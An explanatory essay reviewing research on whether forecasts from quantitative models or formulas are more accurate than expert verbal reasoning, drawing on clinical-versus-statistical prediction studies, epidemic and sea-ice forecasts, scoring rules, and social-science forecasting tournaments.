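# Are experts more accurate when they reason from quantitative models than from verbal argument?

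## What is being compared and how accuracy is scored

An expert can base a forecast on a quantitative model or on verbal argument. A quantitative model is an explicit set of equations, rules or code that turns stated inputs into a numerical prediction. In verbal argument, the expert reasons in words from causes, analogies or principles to a conclusion, without calculating the prediction. Researchers have compared the accuracy of models and human judgment since the 1950s, in fields as different as clinical psychology and epidemiology. The results bear on how much to trust a forecast supported only by verbal argument, as many predictions about advanced AI are, including the gravest.

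*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) compares a model with a group of people who each week forecast how many cases Germany would report over the coming weeks. The model estimated from recent case counts how many others each infected person was infecting, assumed that number would stay constant, and projected infections forward. In a growing epidemic, this roughly continues the latest exponential curve. The people also saw the past counts, but they could use anything else they knew. For example, Germany announced a semi-lockdown on November 2, 2020, and tightened the criteria for testing on November 11. Someone reasoning in words could conclude that fewer contacts and fewer tests would soon stop the rise in reported cases, but the model had no input for either change.

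That October, the human forecasters underestimated the growth in cases, and the model tracked it slightly better. When cases peaked in November, both forecasts overshot, but the model's did so by much more, and the human forecasters adapted faster. Bosse and colleagues can only suppose that they adapted faster because of news of the lockdown.

### Three comparisons

The German case compares a model alone with people alone. People often use the same name for two other comparisons. One is between experts who use a model and experts who do not. The other is between a belief stated as a number and the same belief stated in words.

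Testing whether experts are more accurate when they reason from models requires comparing experts who have a model with experts who don't. Most of the evidence instead compares a model alone with an expert alone, as in the research that the psychologist Paul Meehl began in the 1950s, probably because that comparison is easier to make. To test a formula against a clinician, a researcher needs old case files that contain the clinician's judgments, and a record of what happened to the patients. To compare experts with and without a model, the researcher has to recruit two groups, ask both the same questions, and often wait for the outcomes.

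Showing that a formula is more accurate than an expert doesn't show whether the expert would be more accurate with the formula than without it. The expert might ignore the formula, override it at the wrong moments, or know something that improves on it. A model is also never entirely independent of human judgment because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, researchers use their judgment to build and refine it. They tried not to intervene in their own models during the study, but they changed one setting on November 9.

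Stating a belief as a number is different from reasoning with a quantitative model, since a person who says "70%" may have calculated nothing. A forecast is judgmental if its final number comes from a person's head, whatever that person consulted. The number lets others check the forecast. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) note that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on context, so a forecaster who uses the phrase is almost impossible to prove wrong. Studies of accuracy therefore need numbers from everyone, including people who reasoned in words. Numerical forecasts are easier to score, but that is no evidence that models make them more accurate.

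### What counts as a confirmed model

Some models have been tested far more than others. A polynomial with eight adjustable coefficients will pass exactly through eight annual data points, whatever their values, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it will predict the ninth year accurately.

A model is confirmed when someone has checked its predictions against outcomes that were not used to fit it, under conditions like those in which people now use it. Forecasts of Arctic sea ice show why the outcomes must be new. Many published systems skilfully "predict" the September ice of past years from one to three months ahead. Since 2008 the Sea Ice Outlook, an open collection of forecasts, has gathered predictions made before the outcome was known. According to *A multi-model comparison of September Arctic sea ice seasonal prediction skill*, the published estimates of skill are generally higher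 than the skill of those advance predictions. Differences in years and metrics may explain part of the gap, but its direction is what we would expect if tests on past years overstate skill.

The German model shows why conditions matter. Even if its forecasts had been excellent over weeks of steady growth, a health minister could have inferred very little from that record about its accuracy in the fortnight after a lockdown.

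Some quantitative models use guesses as inputs. An analyst might calculate the probability of a disaster by multiplying five other probabilities, each chosen by judgment. The calculation is explicit, which is useful because anyone can repeat it with different numbers. But errors in the guesses carry through to the result. Weather forecasts also rely on equations, but they are credible because they can be checked against past outcomes, which often don't exist for models built on guesses.

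### Experts who choose models may differ in other ways

If a study finds that experts who used models were more accurate, the models may not be the cause. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of scientists predicted trends such as political polarization. Each team chose its own method, and about half modelled data while about half relied on theory or intuition. Teams were more accurate if a member had published research on the topic or had competed in forecasting tournaments before. If such teams are also more likely to use models, differences between the teams account for part of any gap in accuracy between the methods.

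Statistical adjustment helps with this bias, and the Collaborative included publications, tournament experience and features of the method in one regression. But adjustment cannot account for unmeasured factors, such as how much time a team spent on its entry. The bias could also make models look less accurate than they are, if experts use them mainly for hard questions.

Selection also affects the human forecasts in these comparisons. In the study by Bosse and colleagues, most of the 32 forecasters dropped out after their first submission. Only two took part every week, and both co-wrote the paper.

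Random assignment solves this problem. Tetlock and colleagues ran the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. They randomly assigned forecasters to receive training or none, and to work alone or with others. Training gave forecasters an advantage of about 10%, which can't be explained by keener people choosing to be trained because the assignment was random. The same design would work for testing models if a random half of the experts received one.

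### Baselines

In June 2025 the Sea Ice Outlook collected 27 forecasts of the average extent of Arctic sea ice that September. Bushuk, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Sea Ice Outlook Monthly Report*, sorted them by method. The median was 4.39 million square kilometres for the 17 statistical forecasts and 4.35 million for the nine physical simulations. The only "heuristic" forecast, the Outlook's word for one made by informal methods, was 4.05 million. According to NASA Earth Observatory's *Arctic Sea Ice Ties for 10th-Lowest on Record* (2025), the ice reached its annual minimum of 4.60 million on September 10. The September average cannot be lower than the lowest day, so all three figures were too low, and the heuristic forecast was furthest off.

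That looks like a small win for models. But the figure for September 2024 was 4.38 million. Anyone who had written "same as last year" would have done about as well as the typical model, with no equations at all. (One informal guess against the median of 17 entries is hardly a fair fight either, since errors in opposite directions cancel in a median.)

A baseline is a very simple forecasting rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", and a method that can't beat it has added nothing to accuracy. Hamilton and Stroeve (2016), in *400 predictions*, compared the Outlook's July forecasts from 2008 to 2015 with three baselines. In a typical year the median forecast missed by 432,000 square kilometres, while "same as last year" missed by 555,000, a straight trend line by 503,000 and a curved one by 480,000. The forecasters, most of whom used models of some kind, therefore beat all three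 baselines, but their error was only about 10% smaller than that of the curved trend line.

### The scores

For events that either happen or don't, the usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

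Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. A forecaster who says 70% will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. One who exaggerates to 90% will average 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same score as answering 50% to every question. Statisticians call a score "proper" when forecasters do best on average by reporting the probability they believe, as they do here. Some publications add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" without halving the sum, which doubles every figure.

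Brier scores mean little without a baseline. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day scores 0.25. In a town where it rains on one day in ten, a forecaster who always says 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A score of 0.09 therefore shows great skill in the first town but none in the second. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments whose events differ in frequency. The problem is severe for very rare events, because a forecaster who always gives them a 0% chance scores almost perfectly.

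In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler (2006) proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) for quantities that change over time. It divides the average size of a forecaster's errors by the average size of the errors that a "no change" rule made on the past data. Suppose a monthly series ran 10, 12, 11, 13, 12. The "no change" rule missed by 2, 1, 2 and 1, an average of 1.5. If a forecaster predicts 12, 12 and 13 for the next three months and the true values are 15, 14 and 17, the errors are 3, 2 and 4. They average 3, so the MASE is 3 / 1.5 = 2.

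A MASE of 1 means an error equal to that of "no change" on the earlier data, so the score of 2 does not mean the forecast was twice as bad as "no change" over the same three months. Someone who had repeated the last value, 12, through those months would have missed by 3, 2 and 5 and scored about 2.2, because the months were more volatile than the earlier period. The Forecasting Collaborative, whose tournaments took place in the first year of the pandemic, gives the same warning about its own scores.

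Epidemic forecasters usually give ranges and score them with the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, describes as the field's de facto standard. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain the score in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. For a single range, it is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside. The penalty is the distance of the miss times 2/α, where α is the share of outcomes that should fall outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each case by which the outcome misses the range adds ten to the score.

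Take an 80% range of 100 to 200 cases. If the outcome is 150, the range scores its width, 100. If the outcome is 230, it scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. The weighted version combines several such ranges with the error of the central guess. With one 80% range and a central guess of 150, it comes out like this:

| Forecast | Score if 150 cases occur | Score if 230 cases occur |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly, no range | 0 | 80 |
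| 150, range 140 to 160 | 1.3 | 74.7 |
| 150, range 100 to 200 | 6.7 | 53.3 |

Lower scores are again better, and they are measured in cases. A forecast without a range is scored by its absolute error. A wide range worsens the score slightly when the central guess is right and improves it a lot when the guess is badly wrong. Because the scale of the scores differs between diseases and countries, researchers often divide a forecast's score by that of a reference forecast. A result below 1 means the forecast beat the reference.

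Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time, and 90% ranges should contain the outcome nine times in ten. In the German and Polish study, the human forecasters' 50% ranges for cases two weeks ahead contained the outcome only 36% of the time, and their 90% ranges only 55%. The forecasters were badly overconfident, but their central guesses were still closer to the truth than the model's.

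The forecaster in the dry town who says 10% every day is also perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Suppose a rival gives 20 days in 100 a 50% chance of rain and the other 80 days 0%, and all ten wet days fall among the 20. The rival is just as well calibrated but scores better, 0.05 against 0.09. MacKay calls the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones resolution.

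### Why a few dozen forecasts are not enough

MacKay won the York mathematics department's first World Cup prediction tournament, in 2010, with back-of-the-envelope probabilities, and did much worse once colleagues began to use data from the football federations. This is weak evidence for models, because the winning margin was only 0.002 on the Brier score over 64 matches. MacKay thinks the winner was probably lucky, since by MacKay's rule of thumb a margin has to exceed about 0.02 before skill is the likely explanation.

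The rule comes from comparing a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one who is always 10 percentage points off. The expected gap in their Brier scores is 0.1² = 0.01 per question. When the events are close to coin flips, chance moves the gap on any single question by about 0.1. Averaged over N questions, this noise shrinks to 0.1/√N. The worse forecaster still gets the better score about 27% of the time after 36 questions, and 16% of the time after 100, when the noise equals the expected gap.

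That comparison is with a perfect forecaster. If one forecaster is off by 10 percentage points and another by 12, with unrelated errors, the expected gap between their scores falls to 0.0044, and it takes roughly 5,000 questions for the gap to reach twice the noise. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI forecasters, estimates by a different calculation that it takes between 2,200 and 15,500 predictions to distinguish a forecaster from the market consensus when the difference in skill is small. Large differences take far fewer questions to detect. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament organizers who want to find the best few among thousands of forecasters to ask at least 100 questions.

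All these figures assume that the questions are independent, which they often aren't. Hamilton and Stroeve analysed more than 400 predictions, but these covered only eight Septembers. In 2009 a cool August and September slowed the melting, which made all 41 forecasts too low.

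## Combining evidence by formula or in the head

Predicting whether a prisoner will break parole involves collecting facts, such as earlier convictions and behaviour in an interview, and then combining them into a forecast. Paul Meehl's 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, concerned only the second step. People can combine the facts in their heads, which Meehl called the clinical method. They can also use a fixed formula, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. Researchers call this mechanical prediction.

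Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, complain that critics keep missing this distinction. The dispute is about how to combine the facts about one patient or prisoner once they have been collected, not about whether psychologists learn from both interviews and statistics. The facts put into a formula can be subjective. In 1941, Wittman published a scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy. Some of its 30 items were impressions, including whether a patient's character was "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic", and Wittman set the weights by judgment from earlier studies. The scale predicted the right outcome for about 81% of 343 patients, compared with about 45% for the psychiatric staff.

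*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes an even clearer example. Pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They rated nine features of each biopsy, then its overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own ratings of the nine features modestly predicted survival. The pathologists had seen the relevant signs but lost information when they combined them into an overall rating.

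### What the comparisons found

In the oldest comparison Grove and Meehl know of, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors were favourable for each of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In 1943 Sarbin asked counsellors to predict new college students' grades from a stack of test scores, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. An equation that used only the high school record and one aptitude test predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did, and men's grades better.

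Meehl had found about 20 such studies by 1954. By his count, clinicians did better in only one, and a later correction to its statistics made that one a tie. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, and clinicians in 6% to 16%.

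In their summary of the same project, Grove and Meehl counted one method as "substantially" better only if the gap was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, clinicians did better in 8, and the other 64 showed no substantial difference. If the two methods were equally good, the 72 studies that favored one method should have split roughly evenly. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where clinicians excel, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. Neither training nor experience made much difference.

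In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about counselling psychology from 92 effect sizes in 67 studies. In the most rigorous subset, of 48 effect sizes, formulas were 13% more accurate.

Hiring and university admissions are another useful test, because the experts often know the job or course well. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pools 25 samples from 17 studies and reports correlations between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

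| Outcome | Formula | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Kuncel and colleagues describe the formula's advantage in predicting job performance as an improvement of more than 50%, which is correct for the correlations. But neither method predicts it well. Squaring the correlations shows that the formula accounts for 19% of the variation in performance between workers and the expert for 8%.

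A formula tends to be more accurate on the data used to fit it than on new data. Kuncel and colleagues corrected for this advantage in two ways, and under the stricter correction the formula's lead disappeared for two of the five outcomes. The near-tie in the last row is largely due to one study of 38 students, in which faculty ratings beat the formula by 0.74 to 0.54.

### Why a formula can beat the expert it imitates

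Suppose an admissions officer usually gives grades twice the weight of a test score. An applicant with 8 for grades and 5 for the test scores 21, and one with 7 and 6 scores 20. But the officer reads the first file late on a Friday and marks it down by two points, which puts the second applicant ahead, contrary to the officer's own standards. A formula with the same weights would never make this mistake. If those weights have any merit, the formula will usually be more accurate than the officer.

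The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Brunswik, makes the argument precise. It treats an expert as someone who sees the world through a set of cues, such as test scores, and it splits the expert's accuracy into parts:

r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between judgments and outcomes.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the world is from those cues.
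- Rₛ is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. It falls when the expert applies the weights inconsistently.
- G is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the expert's usual weights are close to the best ones.
- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained in the outcomes and in the judgments. It is high if the expert notices something valid that no weighted sum of the cues captures.

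To build a model of the judge, a researcher collects an expert's judgments on many cases and finds the weights that best reproduce them, without needing to know any outcomes. Since the model follows its weights perfectly, Rₛ becomes 1, the second half of the equation vanishes, and the model's accuracy is G × Rₑ. Replacing the expert with the model therefore eliminates inconsistency but also loses any insight measured by C.

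Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, measured both effects. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from a personality test whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The test yields 11 scores, and clinicians believed that the pattern among them mattered more than any sum, so the task should have suited human judgment. For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The equation then gives

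0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29,

which is close to the 0.28 that Goldberg reports (the inputs are averages over 29 people, so the match isn't exact). The model of the same psychologist scores 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. Inconsistency cost the psychologist about 0.07, and insight beyond the weighted sum won back about 0.05. For the two to break even, C would have had to be about 0.13.

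A gain of 0.03 is small, but any gain is remarkable, since the model contains no information except the psychologist's own judgments. The result also held when Goldberg built the models on a small set of cases and tested them on the rest. A formula derived from actual diagnoses, which adds three of the test's scores and subtracts two others, did much better, at 0.44. The best of the 29 psychologists reached 0.39.

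Averaging people also removes inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' judgments of each patient, the correlation rose to 0.35, higher than the typical model's. A model of these averaged judgments did slightly worse, at 0.33.

Goldberg's small gain is fairly typical. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) reviews 35 studies of bootstrapping, which means replacing a judge with a model of that judge. The model beat the judges in 28 of the 39 tasks listed from medicine, business, education and psychology, and lost in ten, usually by less than 0.1 either way. The judges' largest wins were in estimating IQ from inkblot tests. Kaufmann and Wittmann found no clear evidence that the gain depended on whether the judges were experts or novices.

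### The exact weights matter little

A model of the judge might beat the judge because it captures the expert's wisdom. Dawes and his colleague Corrigan tested this by giving the cues random weights, requiring only that each cue count in the right direction, so that better grades, for example, always raised the prediction. They generated 10,000 such formulas for each data set and averaged their accuracy. They also tried weighting every cue equally, after putting all the cues on a common scale.

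| Prediction | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

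Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges in two of these studies and better in the other two. The judges' weights therefore added little or nothing beyond knowing whether each cue raises or lowers the prediction. Equal weights beat the judges in all four studies, and in three of them also beat weights fitted to past cases.

A formula loses little accuracy when its weights are somewhat wrong. Suppose two cues, X and Y, are unrelated and have the same spread. The formula X + 2Y gives Y twice the weight of X, and 2X + Y does the reverse, yet their predictions correlate at 0.80. Fitting the weights can also reduce accuracy, because a small sample yields unstable weights. According to Dawes, equal weights predict new cases better than fitted weights when the sample has fewer than 15 or 20 cases per cue.

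The formula still depends on people, who have to decide which cues to use and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Dawes argues that expertise lies in making these choices. Chess grandmasters, for instance, consider no more moves than other experts do, but they know which ones to look at. People are worse at weighing cues measured on different scales against each other. Few members of an admissions committee know how many points on an entrance test are worth 0.4 of a grade point, and each member may answer differently from one file to the next.

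### Did the experts have their usual information?

Grove and Meehl found that the clinician had more data than the formula in a majority of studies, and they found no study in which the formula had more. So for most of this research, it is wrong to object that researchers put experts at a disadvantage by making them work from a sheet of test scores without meeting anyone.

Meeting the person didn't help much either. In *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania, where the board followed the interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. None of the interviewers' ratings predicted who would fail on parole within a year (the largest correlation was 0.06). A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still weak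 but better than the interviewers'. In the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues, clinicians did worse relative to formulas when the evidence included interviews.

The objection has more force in medicine. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge several medical studies in which doctors beat the formula, and note that the doctors had examined the patients. *Mortality predictions in the intensive care unit* (2006) pooled 12 studies of patients in their first 24 hours of intensive care and found that physicians predicted deaths more accurately than scoring systems did. The physicians' diagnostic odds ratio, which measures how well predictions separate patients who die from those who survive, was 1.92 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.08). According to *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015), rules for diagnosing disease are rarely better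 than clinical judgment. It attributes the differences mostly to the methods' different thresholds for calling a patient sick, which lead one to miss fewer diseases and the other to raise fewer false alarms.

Dawes and colleagues reply that whatever a doctor notices at the bedside could become another input to the formula. They point to a scoring system for intensive care that was less accurate than clinical judgment in an earlier version but more accurate after it was revised. This is a good defence of formulas as a way of combining evidence, but it is less help to a hospital that has to choose between its doctors and the scoring system it already has.

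Newer studies are mixed, but mostly favour the formulas. *Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies with 33,657 patients. "Gestalt" here means a surgeon's unaided overall impression. Nine of the studies compared surgeons with scoring tools at predicting deaths, and in all nine at least one tool was better at telling high-risk patients from low-risk ones. This comparison slightly favours the tools, because some studies tried several and one built its tool from the same patients. Surgeons also overestimated the risk of death in most of the studies where this could be checked. Tools that included the surgeon's impression did best, much as Dawes and colleagues would have predicted.

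In *Machine-Learning Models Outperform Clinicians in Predicting Postnatal Growth Failure* (2026), nine specialists in newborn care tried to predict which very small babies would fail to grow properly. Their predictions were almost exactly as good as chance, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than they would have by chance. By contrast, *Updating the International Early Warning Score with frailty* (2025) reports that emergency clinicians' impressions predicted critical illness better than a standard warning score did.

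### Convenient outcomes, the wrong experts and ties

Most of these studies predict things that are easy to record within a year or two, such as grades or diagnoses. Formulas might do worse, relative to people, on outcomes that matter more and take longer. Dawes concedes that the outcomes are short-term and explains that most of the studies would otherwise have been infeasible. But the distant future is harder for everyone to predict, and Dawes sees no reason why the accuracy of formulas should decline faster than that of people. Dawes adds that critics had had 25 years to find a counterexample, but this argument is weak because long-term studies are the ones that researchers found hard to run.

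The review by Yang and colleagues includes some direct evidence. One American study followed 5,099 heart surgery patients for five years. It measured accuracy with the C-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had received a higher risk estimate than one who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For deaths within 30 days, the surgeons scored 0.73 and the tool 0.78. For deaths within five years, the surgeons scored 0.64 and the tool 0.72. Both got worse, and the gap widened slightly in the tool's favour. However, the surgeons weren't given a time frame for their estimates, so this is only a rough test. Kaufmann and Wittmann's review also counts against the objection, because models of judges improved on the judges most when the outcome was objective, such as actual sales, and less when it was a test score or another person's opinion.

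Dawes addresses the objection that the studies used mediocre experts by citing a study of 43 loan officers who tried to pick out which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average they classified 74% of the firms correctly. The ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers did better. How well models of the officers' judgments performed depended heavily on how the inputs were prepared. At first most officers were more accurate than their models. After Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios, many of which had very lopsided distributions, 72% of the models were more accurate than their officers.

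In nearly half of the 136 studies, formulas and experts were about equally accurate. Grove and Meehl would count these ties in the formula's favor because it is cheaper, which is reasonable advice for a clinic with a budget but doesn't make the formula more accurate. A person who learns only that a forecast came from a formula and not from an expert should expect it to be somewhat more accurate at best, even in the fields where formulas have done well.

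### Repeated cases with known outcomes

All of this evidence comes from situations that recur. Thousands of prisoners come up for parole, the same facts are available about each, and within a year or so the board learns who reoffended. Researchers can use these records to choose which facts to include, weight them, and check the resulting formula. They often skip the check even when the records exist. *Risk prediction models for enteral nutrition feeding intolerance in critically ill patients* (2025) counts 115 models for predicting which intensive care patients will tolerate tube feeding. Researchers had tested only 36 of them on outside data.

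Dawes proposes formulas for cases without usable outcomes. A graduate school might want students who will flourish over a whole career, which nobody can measure at admission. It can still pick cues that probably go with later success, such as test scores, grades and letters of recommendation, and weight them equally. This may well be better than letting a committee argue, but that inference is an extrapolation from tasks where someone could check the answer.

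Equal weighting also assumes that people know whether each cue should raise or lower the prediction. Kuncel and colleagues argue that hiring formulas still work when a job changes, because a formula fails badly only if a cue reverses direction, which they say nobody has observed in that field. With an unprecedented event, experts may disagree about the direction itself, and equal weights can't settle that. A formula also has no input for a rare decisive fact, such as the broken leg in Meehl's example. Someone forecasting the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet can still list some cues and add them up, but there are no 3,000 earlier cases on which to test the total.

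## Extrapolating past data

Many forecasts concern a single quantity, such as support for a political party next spring or the price of solar panels in 2030. Forecasters don't have thousands of similar cases on which to test a formula, as researchers do for parole decisions, but they often have a record of the quantity's past values. A model can extend this record by a fixed rule, while an expert can look at the same record and reason in words about what will happen next.

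Researchers have compared the two approaches on trends in American society and the cost of energy technologies. The models were more accurate on both subjects, but they made large errors when a trend changed.

### Two tournaments for social scientists

In spring 2020 the Forecasting Collaborative invited researchers to predict 12 monthly measures of American society over the coming year. Six were life satisfaction, positive and negative emotion on Twitter, support for each main party, and the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president. The other six were explicit and implicit measures of bias against Asian Americans, bias against African Americans, and the tendency to associate men with careers and women with family. The explicit measures were based on people's stated attitudes, and the implicit ones on how quickly people paired groups with concepts.

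Every team received the same 39 months of data, which ended in March 2020, and chose which series to forecast. The 86 teams, most of which had one or two members, entered 359 forecasts. A second tournament began that November and ran for six months. Teams now had 45 months of data. Existing teams could revise their forecasts, and new teams could join. This time 120 teams entered 546 forecasts.

Teams described their methods in their own words, and two research assistants sorted the descriptions. A forecast counted as data-driven if the team had applied any statistical method to the past values, from a simple average to a complex time-series model. It counted as intuition or theory if the team had reasoned, for example, that people adapt to bad events and return to their usual level of happiness. The main analysis compares all forecasts that used data, including a few hybrids that also used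 intuition or theory, with those that didn't.

The data-free teams had still seen the data, because everyone entered their forecasts in a spreadsheet that plotted them next to the historical series. The tournaments therefore compared modelling the past values with looking at them and reasoning in words. This is close to a test of whether experts do better with models or with verbal argument, although the distinction is blurry. For example, the best forecast of life satisfaction in the second tournament counted as data-driven, but its method was simply to assume that satisfaction would gradually return to its pre-pandemic average.

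### How much the models helped

Forecasts that used data were more accurate in both tournaments. The difference in method accounted for about 10% of the variation in accuracy in the first (R² = 0.096) and 8% in the second (R² = 0.084). To see how much smaller the errors were, which R² doesn't measure, it's better to divide the data-free forecasts' error by the data-based forecasts' error in each series. A ratio of 2 means the data-free forecasts had twice the error.

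| Series | First tournament | Second tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias against Asian Americans | 2.24 | 1.28 |
| Implicit gender–career bias | 2.11 | 1.15 |
| Explicit bias against Asian Americans | 2.01 | 1.13 |
| Explicit gender–career bias | 1.73 | 2.09 |
| Support for Democrats | 1.44 | 1.61 |
| Life satisfaction | 1.40 | 2.07 |
| Support for Republicans | 1.26 | 1.17 |
| Explicit bias against African Americans | 1.20 | 1.11 |
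| Implicit bias against African Americans | 1.14 | 1.24 |
| Political polarization | 0.87 | 1.09 |
| Positive emotion on Twitter | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Negative emotion on Twitter | 0.77 | 0.79 |

The geometric mean of the ratios is 1.33 in the first tournament and 1.22 in the second, so errors were roughly a quarter to a third larger when forecasters reasoned without a model. The ratio was significantly above 1 for the top three series in the first tournament, and for explicit gender–career bias and life satisfaction in the second. No series had a significant ratio in both tournaments, so it is hard to conclude that models suit some of these topics better than others. Data-free forecasts were not significantly better for any series, though they had smaller errors on both Twitter measures in both tournaments.

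The Collaborative also gave the data to 802 members of the American public. In the first tournament, social scientists who used data were more accurate than the public by 0.39 standard deviations (Cohen's d), while those who reasoned without a model were not significantly more accurate. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen data-based forecast would beat a randomly chosen forecast from the public about 61% of the time.

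In both tournaments, data-driven entries were about 1.7 times as likely to reach the top five as entries based on intuition or theory. UCLA Anderson Review's *Experts Struggle to Accurately Forecast Societal Change* reports that 62% of the top five entries across the 12 series of the first tournament were data-driven and 30% relied on intuition or theory. Those shares alone overstate the advantage of data-driven entries, because 51% of all entries were data-driven and 42% relied on intuition or theory. In the second tournament, data-driven entries made up 65% of the top five and 53% of all entries, against 28% and 39% for intuition and theory.

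Experts do no better when they have less time to think. In related studies that UCLA Anderson Review describes, social scientists made one-off predictions about how the pandemic would affect society. They were no more accurate than the public, and often less accurate.

### Simple rules were hard to beat

The Collaborative compared the teams with three baselines. The first drew forecasts at random from past values, which centred them on the historical average. The second was a random walk, which starts from the latest value and adds changes like those seen before. The third extended a straight line fitted to a stretch of the past data. On average, the teams significantly beat all three baselines in only one of the 12 series in the first tournament and in five in the second. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 comparison, simple algorithms had also done better than political experts.

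Beating all three baselines is a demanding test, because nobody knew in advance which would do best. The teams beat the average of the three baselines in three series in the first tournament and seven in the second. The baselines were also weaker than they could have been, because drawing past values at random adds noise that a plain average avoids. For life satisfaction in the first tournament, the plain average would have had half the error of the random draws.

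Teams that used more complex methods made less accurate forecasts, although complexity explained only about 1% of the variation in accuracy. The research assistants rated each method's complexity on a three-point scale. Assuming a return to the average counted as simple, while ARIMA models, which predict a series from its own earlier values and forecast errors, counted as complex. The coding instructions also classed intuition as simple. Forecasts made without data were less accurate overall, so including intuition should have lowered the measured accuracy of simple methods. The real advantage of simple models over complex ones may therefore be larger.

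One likely reason is that 39 monthly values are a small sample. A model with several adjustable parameters can fit the random variation in those months as well as the trend, and then carry that variation into its forecasts. Dawes's equal weights beat fitted weights in small samples for the same reason.

Teams that used more information about causes weren't significantly more accurate either. Some added outside variables to their models, took account of the expected course of the pandemic, or considered how events might have gone differently. Teams that predicted COVID-19 cases and deaths more accurately weren't significantly better at predicting social trends, so the typical team's errors didn't come from combining a sound theory of society with a bad epidemic forecast.

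The teams' confidence in a forecast was also unrelated to its accuracy, as was their confidence in their own expertise. Whether a team had modelled the past data was therefore a better guide to the accuracy of its forecasts than how confident it was.

### Who used models, and in what year

The teams chose their own methods, so part of the models' apparent advantage may be due to the teams that used them. The comparison between methods adjusts only for which series a team forecast. But previous experience of forecasting tournaments can't explain much of the gap, because only about one entry in six came from a team with such experience.

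The participants may also have been poor modellers. UCLA Anderson Review points out that most social scientists don't have to learn statistical forecasting. The Collaborative published rankings but paid no prizes for accuracy. Professional forecasters might gain more from a model than these teams did, but they might also gain more from careful reasoning in words.

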